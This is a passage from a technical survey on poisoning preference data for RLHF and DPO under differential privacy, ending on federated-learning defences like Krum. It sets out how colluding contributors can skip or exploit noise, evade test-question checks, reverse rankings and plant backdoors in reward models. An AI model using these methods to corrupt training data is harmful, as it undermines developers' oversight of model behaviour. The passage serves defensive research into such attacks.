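If the colluders apply the noise, they do the same damage as before but are much harder to notice, since chance alone produces a shift of at least half a standard error about 60% of the time. If they skip it, they do four times the damage, which would take about 820 people without privacy. Skipping the noise again produces a shift of two standard errors, but that helps only a defender who already knows from another source that opinion is evenly split.

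Noise also makes it harder to expose a single bad contributor with test questions. Suppose good contributors answer 90% of these correctly and a bad one answers 70% correctly. Without noise, about 21 questions are enough to make the gap twice the sampling error. With randomised response on every answer, it takes about 110 questions at ε = 1 and 410 at ε = 0.5. The number grows roughly as c(ε) squared, because noise shrinks the visible gap by a factor of c(ε) and the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

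Comparing two contributors with each other is even harder because both sets of labels are noisy. The gap in their agreement is multiplied by c(ε)², so the number of shared labels needed to detect it grows as 1/c(ε)⁴. Detecting the two colluders in the earlier example took about 1,400 shared labels at ε = 1 and would take about 16,000 at ε = 0.5.

A defender can detect contributors who skip the noise on every label by checking their responses to questions with known answers. At ε = 0.5, a contributor who applies the noise can match the known answers at most about 62% of the time in the long run, so one who scores 90% over many questions has almost certainly skipped it. This check requires the defender to link labels from the same contributor, and a careful colluder could evade it by applying the noise everywhere except on the few comparisons that matter to the attack.

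### Why a cleverer server can't solve the problem

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that a developer can't remove the problem by finding a better way to add noise or a better way to combine the labels, such as discarding outliers. The proof covers every non-interactive local protocol, meaning one in which each contributor sends a single message and the server sends no follow-up questions. The attacker controls m of the n contributors and can make them send anything. The server isn't told which ones they are.

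The weakness follows from the privacy guarantee. Under strong local privacy, a message barely depends on the contributor's true answer, so even a large change in opinion changes the messages only slightly. To measure opinion at all, the server's estimate has to be highly sensitive to small changes in the messages, which a few colluders can produce.

The proof first shows that any attack on randomised response also works against every other protocol for yes-or-no data. Earlier work had shown that any ε-private way of randomising a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to applying randomised response and then processing the result. An attacker can therefore choose the result of the randomised response, process it as the protocol would and send the output.

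In the second step, the attacker picks m contributors at random and makes them all send "A". If honest opinion is evenly split, the number of A labels is m plus the number of heads in n − m tosses of a fair coin. Cheu and colleagues compare this with an honest population in which A leads B by

c(ε) · [m/n + √(2 ln 6 / n)].

In that case, the number of A labels is the number of heads in n tosses of a slightly biased coin. The likely values of the two counts overlap so much that no method can reliably tell which situation produced a given count. In the example above, the server could not reliably distinguish an evenly split population with 200 colluders from an honest one in which A leads by 16 percentage points. The colluders account for about half of that lead, and ordinary random error accounts for the rest.

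The theorem guarantees an error of at least half this lead in one of the two situations, but only with a probability of at least 1 in 78. It therefore shows how the vulnerability grows with privacy better than it shows how often an attack succeeds. With ordinary randomised response, m colluders can change A's estimated lead by at most 2c(ε)m/n, so no other protocol can be much more resistant than this one.

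Robust statistics is a family of methods designed to give good estimates even when a minority of the data is arbitrary. Cheu and colleagues conclude that no such method can remove the extra vulnerability if it works only from the noisy messages. The proof doesn't cover a defender who has other information, such as account records or a set of labels from trusted staff.

### When contributors have more than two options

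Colluders gain more influence when each contributor picks one of many options and the server wants to know the share of each. With d options, colluders who merely lie can distort the estimated shares by about m/n, adding up the errors over all the options. Colluders who send arbitrary messages can distort them by about

(m/n) · √d/ε,

apart from a factor that changes very slowly with n.

To do this, the attacker divides the options at random into two halves and tries to make one half look more popular. A private message must hide which option a contributor chose, and for most random divisions it hides even more thoroughly which half that option is in. Cheu and colleagues show that the effective privacy budget for the half is only about ε/√d. The attacker can then use the attack on yes-or-no data, which is more powerful at a smaller budget.

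They also calculate a breakdown point, the share of colluders beyond which no protocol can guarantee a meaningful estimate. It is roughly ε for a yes-or-no question and ε/√d for estimating the shares of d options. Ignoring constants, the second formula at ε = 0.5 gives about 5% of contributors with 100 options and 0.5% with 10,000.

An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine answers chose among 362,880 possible orders, whereas a single preference comparison has only two options. If contributors sent the whole order as one private message, and the developer wanted to know how common each order was, the breakdown point at ε = 0.5 would be below 0.1%. However, a reward model needs only the 36 comparisons between pairs of answers.

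For a set of yes-or-no questions like these, Cheu and colleagues analyse a safer design that assigns each contributor to one question at random. Colluders can then distort any single result by at most about m/(εn), however many questions there are. The results are less accurate, though, because fewer people answer each question.

The design works only if the attacker can't choose accounts after seeing the assignments. If 10,000 contributors each answer one of 100 questions, an attacker with 200 randomly assigned accounts has about two per question. But an attacker who already knows the assignments could take over all 100 accounts on a single question. A developer who uses local noise should therefore assign questions only after contributors have joined.

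Protocols that are equally accurate with honest contributors can differ greatly in how well they resist attack. In k-ary randomised response, a contributor sends either the true option or, with a known probability, a different one chosen at random. In optimised unary encoding, a contributor sends a noisy yes or no for every option. Kato and colleagues reproduce formulas from earlier work for how much an attacker can promote one option. With ten options, ε = 1 and 2% fake contributors, the attacker adds about 12 percentage points to a rare option's estimated share under k-ary randomised response and about 6 under unary encoding. Fake contributors who applied the noise honestly would add only 2.

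### From surveys to reward models and DPO

Training a model on preferences is more complicated than estimating a share, because the comparisons involve many different prompts and answers. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found the same correction factor in their analysis of RLHF and DPO. They distinguish an adversary who changes labels before the noise is added, which corresponds to lying, from one who changes them afterwards. The second kind includes contributors who skip the noise and intruders who alter the stored labels.

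Their analysis of RLHF assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features. For DPO, they make a similar assumption about the language model's probabilities. In both cases, training comes down to estimating the weights from noisy labels. The standard loss uses a label of 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. To correct for randomised response, they replace each received label z with

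c(ε) · (z + p − 1),

where p is again the probability that a label stays true. At ε = 0.5, a received 1 counts as about 2.5 and a received 0 as about −1.5. These values average out to the true label. If someone flips a label before the noise, its average value changes by 1. If someone flips it after the noise, its value changes by c(ε), or about 4.1.

This difference carries through to the trained model. Zhou and colleagues measure how much lower its expected reward is than that of the best possible model. When the comparisons test every feature well, the shortfall for RLHF is at most a constant times

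- α/(γξ) + [c(ε)/(γξ)] · √(ln(1/η)/n) if the adversary acts before the noise
- c(ε)α/(γξ) + [c(ε)/(γξ)] · √(ln(1/η)/n) if the adversary acts after it.

Here α is the share of labels the adversary can change, n is the number of comparisons and η is the probability that the bound fails. The number γ is small when rewards can differ widely, and ξ is small when the data cover some features poorly. The second term shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons. The first term doesn't, so more data can overcome the noise but not a fixed share of poisoned labels. At ε = 0.5, changing 2% of labels after the noise is added gives the same bound as changing about 8% before it.

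The bounds are weaker when some features are poorly tested. For both RLHF and DPO, they are then proportional to

- √α/γ + [c(ε)/γ] · √((d + ln(1/η))/n) for tampering before the noise
- c(ε)√α/γ + [c(ε)/γ] · √((d + ln(1/η))/n) for tampering after it,

plus a small term from the method used to stabilise the estimate. Here d is the number of features.

The factor that multiplies these bounds differs between RLHF and DPO. For RLHF, it depends on how well the data cover the good answers that the developer hopes to match. For DPO, it depends on how well the data cover the answers of the worst-covered model that training could produce, and it is often much larger. This fits the experiments in which DPO needed less poison than PPO. However, the theorem's version of RLHF avoids answers whose rewards are uncertain, which ordinary PPO doesn't do.

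These results are upper limits on the damage, so a higher limit for tampering after the noise doesn't prove that it does more harm. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor c(ε) is unavoidable when the data test every feature well, because it is unavoidable when estimating an average. For the weaker bounds, they lean towards c(ε) being unavoidable in their appendix, but suggest in their conclusion that a better analysis might reduce it to √c(ε). The dependence on √α may also be too pessimistic, since the best known lower limit is proportional to α.

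The theorem for surveys settles the special case where all contributors judge the same two answers. Estimating the gap in reward then amounts to estimating a share, so the factor c(ε) is real. It is still an open question how much of that factor remains when comparisons are spread over many prompts. *SquareχPO* and a later paper, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), study the same two orders of noise and tampering under a somewhat different model of corruption. In the later paper, as in Zhou and colleagues' work, the training method can be run without knowing which order applies.

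Zhou and colleagues also tested the difference on GPT2-large, a small, old language model. GPT-4o generated 1,697 financial questions, each with a low-risk and a high-risk answer, and the low-risk answer counted as preferred. The researchers corrupted 10% of the labels either before or after adding noise, then trained the model with a version of DPO that corrects for the noise. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, compared the trained model's answers with those from before preference training. The win rates below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations. The shares of wrong labels are calculated from the experiment's settings.

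| ε | Corruption | Wrong labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the noise | 32% | 69.6% ± 5.1 |
| 1 | After the noise | 34% | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | None | 38% | 65.8% ± 5.6 |
| 0.5 | Before the noise | 40% | 64.4% ± 2.8 |
| 0.5 | After the noise | 44% | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

Corrupting labels before the noise is added does less harm than corrupting them afterward, because the noise flips some of the false labels back. At ε = 0.5, corruption before the noise made little difference to the win rate, while corruption after it lowered the win rate by about seven points. This gap is fairly clear, but the one at ε = 1 could easily be due to chance.

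The experiment tests only the order of noise and corruption, since the researchers chose the false labels at random. A real attacker would choose them for their effect on the model, as in the attacks that needed less than 1% of the data. The dataset is also small, with about 170 questions left for testing. A larger experiment with a current model and a targeted attack would be much more informative.

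### Attacks on private rankings

Many developers use feedback to rank things, and a small change in the estimates can reverse the order of two items with close estimates. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that collects one item from each user under local privacy and ranks the items by how many users have them. The attacker adds fake users who don't add the noise that local privacy calls for, in order to move chosen items up or down the ranking.

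The attacker first works out how many fake users it takes for one item to overtake another. If the leading item has L more genuine users, this number is about (p − q)L. Here p is the probability that a user reports their own item, and q is the probability that a user with some other item reports this one. Under k-ary randomised response with d items,

p − q = (exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + d − 1).

With two items, the ratio of fake users to the lead they can cancel is exactly 1/c(ε), so about 245 fake users can cancel a lead of 1,000 at ε = 0.5. With 100 items and ε = 1, only about 17 can cancel the same lead, because the noise scatters most reports among the other items.

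The attack then greedily chooses the reversal that serves its goal with the fewest fake users, assigns that many, recalculates how many each remaining reversal needs, and repeats until no fake users are left. Unary encoding makes this easier because one message can support several items. With 100 items and ε = 1, an honest message contains about 27 yes answers, so a fake user can support about 27 items at once without sending an unusual number of yes answers.

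Zhan and colleagues tested the attack on a synthetic dataset, on ages from US census data and on alarm records from the San Francisco Fire Department. They measured success by the number of pairs whose order the attack reversed. When the goal was to push items down, success fell as ε rose from 0.5 to 6, so stronger privacy made the attack more effective. Fake users who applied the noise honestly achieved little.

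Moving items up the ranking was easier. In the synthetic data, with 100,000 genuine users and ε = 1, the noise brought the counts so close together that ten target items averaged about 1,000 reports each while the most common item had 1,109. With 5,000 fake users, an attacker could give each target about 500 more reports and send all ten to the top. Against k-ary randomised response, attackers who knew only an earlier ranking and the approximate range of the counts still achieved at least 80% of what fully informed attackers did.

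Part of this success comes from how unreliable such rankings already are. With 100,000 users, 100 items and ε = 1, a lead of 1,000 genuine users shrinks to an expected 17 reports, while the random error in the difference is about 44. By this rough calculation, the noise alone would put the two items in the wrong order about 35% of the time. A developer who needs a dependable ranking would have to weaken the privacy protection or collect far more data, and weaker privacy would also make the attack harder.

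Existing defences did poorly against the attack. One rescales the estimates to be positive and add up to one, which leaves the items' order unchanged. Another looks for groups of users who report the same combination of items, but the attack varies its combinations. A third, LDPRecover, estimates how many reports came from fake users and subtracts them, but this reduced the attack's success only slightly. A version given the attacker's target items did better but still left much of the damage.

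The results apply most directly to feedback in which each person picks a favourite from a fixed list, such as the best of several models. Rankings of language models usually come from pairwise votes instead, which a Bradley-Terry calculation turns into scores. Reversing the order of two closely ranked models should still take few manipulated votes under local noise, but the exact number would differ.

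### Making contributors prove that they added the noise

If skipping the noise is what gives colluders their extra power, a server can try to make it impossible. Kato and colleagues do this with cryptography, building on a 2004 technique for randomised response. Their protocol lets the server check that a contributor applied the right amount of noise without revealing the true label. For a choice between two answers at ε = 1, it works roughly as follows:

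1. The server secretly chooses a position between 1 and 100.
2. The contributor writes a list of 100 labels in random order. The true label fills 73 places and the other label fills 27.
3. The contributor encrypts each entry so that nobody can change it later, and sends the list. A method called oblivious transfer lets the server open only the entry at its chosen position. The contributor doesn't learn which entry that is.
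4. The contributor proves that every entry is a valid label and that the list contains 73 of one label and 27 of the other. The proofs don't reveal which label is in the majority.
5. If both proofs are correct, the server keeps the opened entry as the contributor's noisy label. Otherwise it stops.

The opened entry is the true label with 73% probability, just as in ordinary randomised response. The contributor can't influence the outcome, because the server chose the position. The server sees only one entry, so it can't be any more certain of the true label than in ordinary randomised response. This privacy would hold even against a server with unlimited computing power, while the protection against cheating relies on a standard assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

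All this adds a lot of communication and computation to a single click. By a count of the steps, the contributor has to send about 800 large numbers for one label, over several rounds of messages. Kato and colleagues found that data use and running time generally grew with the length of the list and the number of options. A shorter list reduces both but matches the intended noise level less closely. In tests on an ordinary workstation, they judged the overhead acceptable. Preference comparisons need less data and time because they have only two options, though a company with millions of users might still find the overhead hard to justify.

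Zhan and colleagues describe a related check, a 2023 scheme that uses zero-knowledge proofs to stop fake users from forging their messages. Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, address the reverse problem, in which the organisation that publishes private statistics could distort them and blame the noise. Their method makes the organisation prove that it generated the noise honestly.

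Even a perfect check can't stop a contributor from lying. A colluder can fill 73 places with the false label and 27 with the true one, and both proofs will succeed. In the example with 200 colluders, the check would reduce the shift in A's share from 0.041 to 0.010. In Zhou and colleagues' bounds, it would remove c(ε) from the term for poisoned labels. The noise remains, so the smaller shift is still only half a standard error, and the defender is no more likely to notice it.

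Kato and colleagues leave the problem of lying to other fields, such as game theory and methods for finding the truth among conflicting reports. These approaches are harder to apply to preferences, which often have no correct answer. The protocol also doesn't limit how many accounts one person can use, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts can pass the check 1,000 times.

Central privacy prevents output manipulation without any of this cryptography. As *SquareχPO* (2025) points out, contributors can then corrupt labels only before the noise.

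## Theory of private training and the limits it sets on a poisoner

When a trusted trainer adds the noise, privacy can hinder a poisoner. A differentially private trainer produces nearly the same range of models with or without any single record, so a few false records can't change the result much. The trainer doesn't have to find those records or guess what the attacker wants. In principle, the developer would have a proven limit on the damage even if contributors stayed anonymous. But this limit weakens exponentially with the number of false records, and at many of the privacy budgets in recent experiments it rules out very little.

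### How the guarantee fades

To compare a clean dataset D with a poisoned one that differs in k records, imagine altering the records one at a time, which gives a chain D, D₁, D₂, …, D_k. Each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most exp(ε), so for any set S of possible models

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ exp(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S].

This property is called group privacy. It holds for any outcome, such as "the model gives harmful answers when the prompt contains a secret word". At ε = 0.1, ten altered records can make that outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 1, five altered records can make it at most 148 times as likely.

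The strength of this protection depends on how likely the outcome would be without poisoning. The table assumes that training on clean data would produce the backdoored model once in 1,000 runs.

| ε | Altered records | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 1 | 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | No limit |
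| 8 | 1 | 2,981 | No limit |

If the backdoor would arise once in a thousand clean runs, the limit disappears once kε, the number of poisoned records times the privacy parameter, reaches about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If it would arise only once in a million, the limit disappears at 13.8, so a backdoor 1,000 times rarer only doubles the number of records covered. Rando and Tramèr backdoored a reward model with 212 poisoned comparisons. Even with one-in-a-million odds, ε would have to be below about 0.065 for the guarantee to limit an attack of that size.

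If δ is above zero, the bound also grows by δ[exp(kε) − 1]/[exp(ε) − 1]. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds less than 0.1 percentage points for five altered records but 13 points for ten.

A private method can be harder to attack than its guarantee suggests, but some are almost as easy to attack as their guarantee allows. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains models on answers from the World Values Survey. One of its methods is the exponential mechanism, a standard private way to choose among options. The mechanism picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(ε × count/2), where the count is the number of respondents who gave that answer. Suppose ε is 1 and there are two answers, A and B, with B ahead by ten respondents. The mechanism then picks A 0.7% of the time. If five respondents switch from B to A,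 the answers are tied and it picks A 50% of the time, about 75 times as often.

### Attacks on private learners

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) studies how well this protection works against an attacker who looks for the most damaging changes. The attacker knows the whole training set, the training method and the distribution of the noise, but not the particular noise the trainer draws. The attacker can change, add or delete up to k records.

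A cost measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, and J is its average over the noise. If the cost can't be negative, group privacy implies

J(poisoned data) ≥ exp(−kε) · J(clean data).

To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must therefore alter at least ln(τ)/ε records. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 but only 3 at ε = 1. No attack can reduce the cost to zero when δ is zero, but a positive δ weakens this guarantee. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the proof rules out a zero cost only for attackers who alter fewer than 93 records, and that threshold is lower if the clean model is already fairly close to the attacker's goal.

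Ma and colleagues then attacked two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attack that generally worked best first calculated small changes to every record and picked the k records that changed most. It then adjusted those k records step by step to lower the average cost.

On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering 10 points had little effect, but altering more moved the model steadily towards the attacker's goal. On medical data from 310 patients at the same ε, the attack pushed the learners towards classifying a small group of patients with abnormal spines as normal. On data about 1,598 red wines with ε = 1, altering 100 records, or 6.3%, raised the predicted quality of a bad wine substantially.

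With 100 altered records and ε = 1, the guarantee allows a factor of exp(100), which is too large to be a practical limit. The attacks still fell short of what the theory permits. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic because it does not account for how a particular learner works, or that a better attack might reach it. The learners were simple models with at most 11 features. In the classification tests the attacker altered the features but not the labels, which resembles injecting new comparisons more than flipping preferences.

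### Private methods and robust methods

Private training protects against a fixed number of false records, whereas robust statistics protects against a fixed share of them, such as 5%, however large the dataset is.

*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) shows how to convert between privacy and robustness. A private method is automatically somewhat robust. Suppose its error is unacceptably large with probability β on clean data. Group privacy limits how much altering k records can raise the probability of any outcome, so the method then fails with probability at most exp(kε)β. If it fails once in a million runs on clean data at ε = 1, it still fails less than 1% of the time after nine altered records. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% after 50 altered records, it would have to fail on clean data only about twice in 10²⁴ runs.

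Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, cite earlier work showing that private methods with extremely low failure rates can withstand corruption of a constant share of the data. But they add that most existing private methods that run in a reasonable time don't have failure rates that low.

The opposite conversion turns a robust method into a private one. For every possible answer t, it counts how many records someone would have to change before the robust method returned t. It then chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε × count/2). The choice is private because changing one record changes each count by at most one. Answers far from the truth are unlikely because someone would have to change many records before a robust method returned them. Both groups of researchers found this conversion independently.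 It can be very slow to compute, though Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some important problems.

By combining the two directions, Asi and colleagues prove an equivalence for estimating a single number from n records. The best achievable error under ε-differential privacy is the same, up to a constant factor, as the best achievable error when an attacker can corrupt a share of about

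log(n)/(nε)

of the records. The proof requires that the number lies in a known range, that the clean records are independent draws from one distribution, that ε is well above log(n)/n and that the methods rarely fail. For problems with d dimensions, the match weakens by a factor of about d.

For 10,000 records and ε = 1, the formula implies that privacy protects against roughly nine poisoned records, ignoring constants. An attack that poisons 0.5% of the data uses fifty, and protecting against that many would require an ε of about 0.18. Privacy at ε = 1 therefore doesn't by itself protect against a fifty-record attack, though such an attack could still fail.

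Collecting more data doesn't close the gap unless the developer also lowers ε. With a million records and ε = 1, the formula covers about 14 records, while 0.5% of the data is 5,000. But the accuracy lost to privacy in these problems is usually proportional to 1/(nε), so a developer with ten times as much data can use a tenth of the ε and lose about the same amount of accuracy. The formula then covers about ten times as many poisoned records.

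A trainer can also combine privacy with resistance to poisoning. Hopkins and colleagues construct a private method for estimating the mean of normally distributed data in many dimensions. If an attacker corrupts a share η of the records, the extra error is at most roughly η standard deviations, apart from a slowly growing factor, and doesn't depend on ε. Corrupting 0.5% of the records would therefore shift the estimate only slightly. This resistance comes from the robust method inside the procedure, not from the noise added for privacy.

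Hopkins and colleagues say the link between privacy and robustness holds for "nice enough" problems but is more subtle in general. Neither paper's theorems cover training a reward model with billions of parameters, which is very different from estimating an average.

### Records, labels and people

The number k counts protected units, so the choice of unit largely determines how useful the guarantee is against a real contributor. With a record-level budget of 0.1, a person who contributes 100 labels can make an outcome up to 22,000 times as likely. A user-level budget of 0.1 would limit the same person to a factor of 1.1.

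The difference is even larger for professional annotators. The 70 people behind PKU-SafeRLHF each labelled about 4,700 pairs on average, so a record-level guarantee at any practical ε puts no meaningful limit on what one of them could do. A user-level budget of 1 would limit one annotator's influence to a factor of 2.7 and that of four colluding annotators to a factor of 55.

A user-level guarantee applies to each account separately, so an attacker with ten accounts counts as ten users. User-level privacy, the form that best limits a poisoner, also requires linking contributions from the same account, which full anonymity prevents.

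Label-level privacy limits what an attacker can achieve by flipping labels, but not by changing the text. The guarantee applies only if the text is fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who injects prompts containing a secret word, along with harmful answers.

### Private alignment methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to train language models on preferences with differential privacy. They designed these methods to protect contributors and mainly measured how much the protection reduces performance. The results show whether a model can still perform well when the privacy budget is small enough to also constrain a poisoner.

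Zhang and colleagues' method is the only one of the five compared here that protects all of a person's labels together. To remove outliers, the trainer counts at each step, for each user in a batch, how many others have a similar average gradient. It drops users who resemble fewer than half of the batch, keeps those who resemble at least two thirds and keeps the rest with a probability in between. Training stops if, before any users are dropped, too few resemble one another.

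This step is meant to reduce noise, but it also acts somewhat like a poisoning filter, since it would drop a user whose labels pull the model in an unusual direction. It would probably miss someone who lied on only a few labels, because that person's average would still look normal. It could also exclude honest people with minority views. By a rough calculation, users with very unusual labels could halt training if they made up more than about 11% of the batch.

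In a summarisation test with 1,800 users who each contributed 50 labels, private training improved the Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) only when the privacy guarantee was weak. At ε = 3, GPT-4 chose the trained model over the same model before preference training only 39% of the time, so private training had made the model worse. At ε = 8 the figure was 63%, but the guarantee at that budget allows a single malicious user to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely.

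PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, protects one preference label at a time and achieves much better results. It relies on the fact that reversing a label changes the DPO gradient along a single direction that depends only on the text. If ψ is the weight with which a comparison pulls on the model in ordinary DPO, PrivDPO replaces it with

- ψ + 1/(exp(ε) − 1), with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1)
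- ψ − 1 − 1/(exp(ε) − 1) otherwise.

At ε = 1, the weight becomes ψ + 0.58 in 73% of cases and ψ − 1.58 in the other 27%. The average is still exactly ψ. For a single pass over the data, this is mathematically the same as randomised response with the correction described in the previous section, except that the trainer does the flipping. Contributors therefore can't skip the noise, but false labels still have their full effect on average.

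On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters trained with PrivDPO at ε = 1 ranked 64.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 66.2% for ordinary DPO and 62.7% for randomised response without the correction. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's accuracy was 61.1%. The researchers mostly used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also tried DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, which protects the whole comparison. It caps the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to all of the model's parameters. A Qwen2.5 model of similar size trained this way ranked only 55% of pairs correctly even at ε = 16, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long. PrivDPO lacks the gradient cap, which directly limits how much any one record can influence training, whatever its text.

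PrivDPO's preparation stage could help an attacker who controls the text. Developers often begin by training the model to imitate the preferred answers, which would reveal the preferences. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training it to imitate both answers in each pair equally. Flipping a label has no effect at this stage, but the model learns to imitate an injected harmful answer whether it is labeled preferred or rejected.

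Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace the real comparisons with artificial ones. Their method protects each whole record, including the prompt and both answers. Tightening privacy reduced the trained model's performance only slightly. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 57.5% of the time without privacy noise and 55.1% at ε = 0.5.

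The synthetic data also beat private training on the real comparisons, which scored 35.0% at ε = 0.5. Much of this advantage seems to come from the model that generates the synthetic answers. In another test, the synthetic data did worse than the real data on two of three models when Llama 3 8B generated the answers at ε = 4, but better on all three when Qwen 3 did. Gao and Yang report that their method still did better than the others when all methods used the same model to generate answers or the same prompts.

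The survey study by Qi and colleagues starts from 94 questions, each reworded 20 times, and gives each question one label, usually the median answer. Randomised response on these labels matched training without privacy, with an average error of 0.089 compared with 0.092 for non-private training, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this was at ε = 16, and even at the stricter ε = 9 randomised response would change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels on average. DP-SGD's lowest error was 0.145, at ε = 513.

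In this method the noise protects the combined label, so the median is the main limit on a dishonest respondent. One person usually barely moves a median, but if respondents are evenly split between the two ends of the scale, one person can move it from one end to the other. One person among n can move a mean by at most 1/n of the scale. A privacy budget of 1 per question adds up to 94 for a respondent's whole questionnaire.

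In the fifth method, contributors add the noise themselves. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) analyse the usual form of RLHF, which penalises drift from the starting model, when randomised response protects every label before the trainer sees it. They prove that this protection divides the effective number of labels by c(ε)², the square of the correction factor in the previous section. At ε = 1, 10,000 private labels are as useful as about 2,100 ordinary ones, and at ε = 0.5, about 600. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better under the same conditions. Their analysis assumes that contributors label honestly and add the noise as instructed.

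| Method | Who adds the noise | Protected unit | Cost in performance | Poisoning tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, user-level RLHF | Trainer | All of one person's labels | Worse than no preference training at ε = 3; better at ε = 8 | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | Trainer | One label | 1.3 points of accuracy at ε = 1 and 5.1 at ε = 0.5 on Llama 3.2 | No |
| Gao and Yang, synthetic preferences | Trainer | One whole comparison | 2.4 points of win rate at ε = 0.5 on Anthropic data | No |
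| Qi and colleagues, randomised response on survey data | Trainer | One combined survey label | None at ε = 16, with almost no noise | No |
| Wu and colleagues, KL-regularised RLHF | Contributor | One label | About 79% of the useful labels at ε = 1 | No |

PrivDPO and synthetic preferences show that training with an ε of 0.5 to 1 per label or comparison is practical. Group privacy then meaningfully limits the effect of a handful of poisoned records, perhaps up to about 25 at ε = 0.5 for a very rare outcome. The attacks in the earlier experiments used about 90 poisoned labels or more. The noise might still weaken those attacks, but the guarantee doesn't establish this, so it would have to be tested experimentally.

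### What an auditor can trace in synthetic preferences

A developer who trains a model on synthetic preferences could delete the real ones to protect privacy. If the model later behaved strangely, an auditor would have to look for the cause in the synthetic data. How much evidence remained there would depend on how the real preferences had shaped it.

The procedure of Gao and Yang has five steps:

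1. Convert each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's.
2. Use a private method to reduce these differences to 20 numbers.
3. Sort the comparisons into five clusters of similar preferences, again privately.
4. Train a simple private reward model for each cluster, which consists of 20 weights.
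5. For each prompt from a public collection, have a language model write five answers. Pick a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and use its reward model to select the best and worst answers as a new comparison.

The real comparisons influence the result only through the reduction to 20 numbers, the clusters and their sizes, and 100 reward weights. No contributor's prompt or answer appears in the synthetic data. This should block many backdoors, because a secret word in an injected prompt never reaches the final model unless a public prompt contains it. The attacker also can't supply harmful answers and can only influence the choice among answers the language model writes.

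A broad bias could survive more easily. If enough contributors consistently preferred longer answers or praise for a company, the reward weights could encode that preference and carry it over to thousands of new prompts. Clustering might even help a coordinated group, because it puts similar preferences together. A group that dominated a cluster containing 5% of the data would determine the choice in about 5% of the synthetic comparisons. The method discards very small clusters, but this would remove only the smallest groups.

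An auditor could examine what each cluster rewards, remove one that looks suspicious, and generate the data again. If the developer has kept the reward models, this requires no access to the original records and causes no further privacy loss. But the auditor couldn't tell from the weights whether the cluster came from colluding accounts or from honest people with unusual tastes.

Tracing the bias to a particular record is harder still, because the privacy guarantee is designed to prevent it. Jiang and colleagues prove that a private result can change an observer's odds about a single protected label by at most a factor of exp(ε). The same reasoning applies to whole records if we ignore δ. At ε = 1, an auditor who starts out thinking a record is equally likely to be honest or false could therefore become at most 73% sure.

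A membership inference test by Gao and Yang suggests that even less information remains in practice. At ε = 4, their attack scored 0.62 to 0.70 against models trained privately on the real comparisons, but only about 0.51 against models trained on synthetic preferences (0.5 is chance). An auditor who used the same technique to find out whether a suspect's comparisons had influenced a model trained on synthetic preferences would do little better than guess.

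The guarantee is weaker for someone who contributed hundreds of records, so it doesn't rule out tracing a prolific poisoner. The auditor would still need that person's original comparisons to know what to look for. A developer could keep them under restricted access for audits, but contributors would then have to trust the developer to protect data that would otherwise have been deleted.

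## Federated-learning experiments on noise and anomaly detection

In federated learning, contributors send model updates, which are long lists of numbers. Many defences look for attackers by comparing these lists, and adding noise to every update makes the comparison less reliable. Experiments confirm this for some defences but not all. In one set of tests, noise hid every malicious update from a defence called DeepSight. Another defence, FreqFed, caught most of the malicious updates that had noise but missed those without it.

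### How a server spots a bad update

An ordinary server averages the updates, so one contributor who sends large enough numbers can move the average anywhere. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that compares the updates with one another. Some rules use the distance between two updates, which is small when both would change the model in nearly the same way. Others use the angle, usually measured as cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Many defences then cluster the updates and drop those outside the main cluster.

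Krum is a classic rule based on distance, introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything at all.) Suppose n contributors send updates g₁ to gₙ, and at most f of them are malicious. Krum gives each update the score

s_i = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²,

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i. The server then uses the update with the lowest score. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

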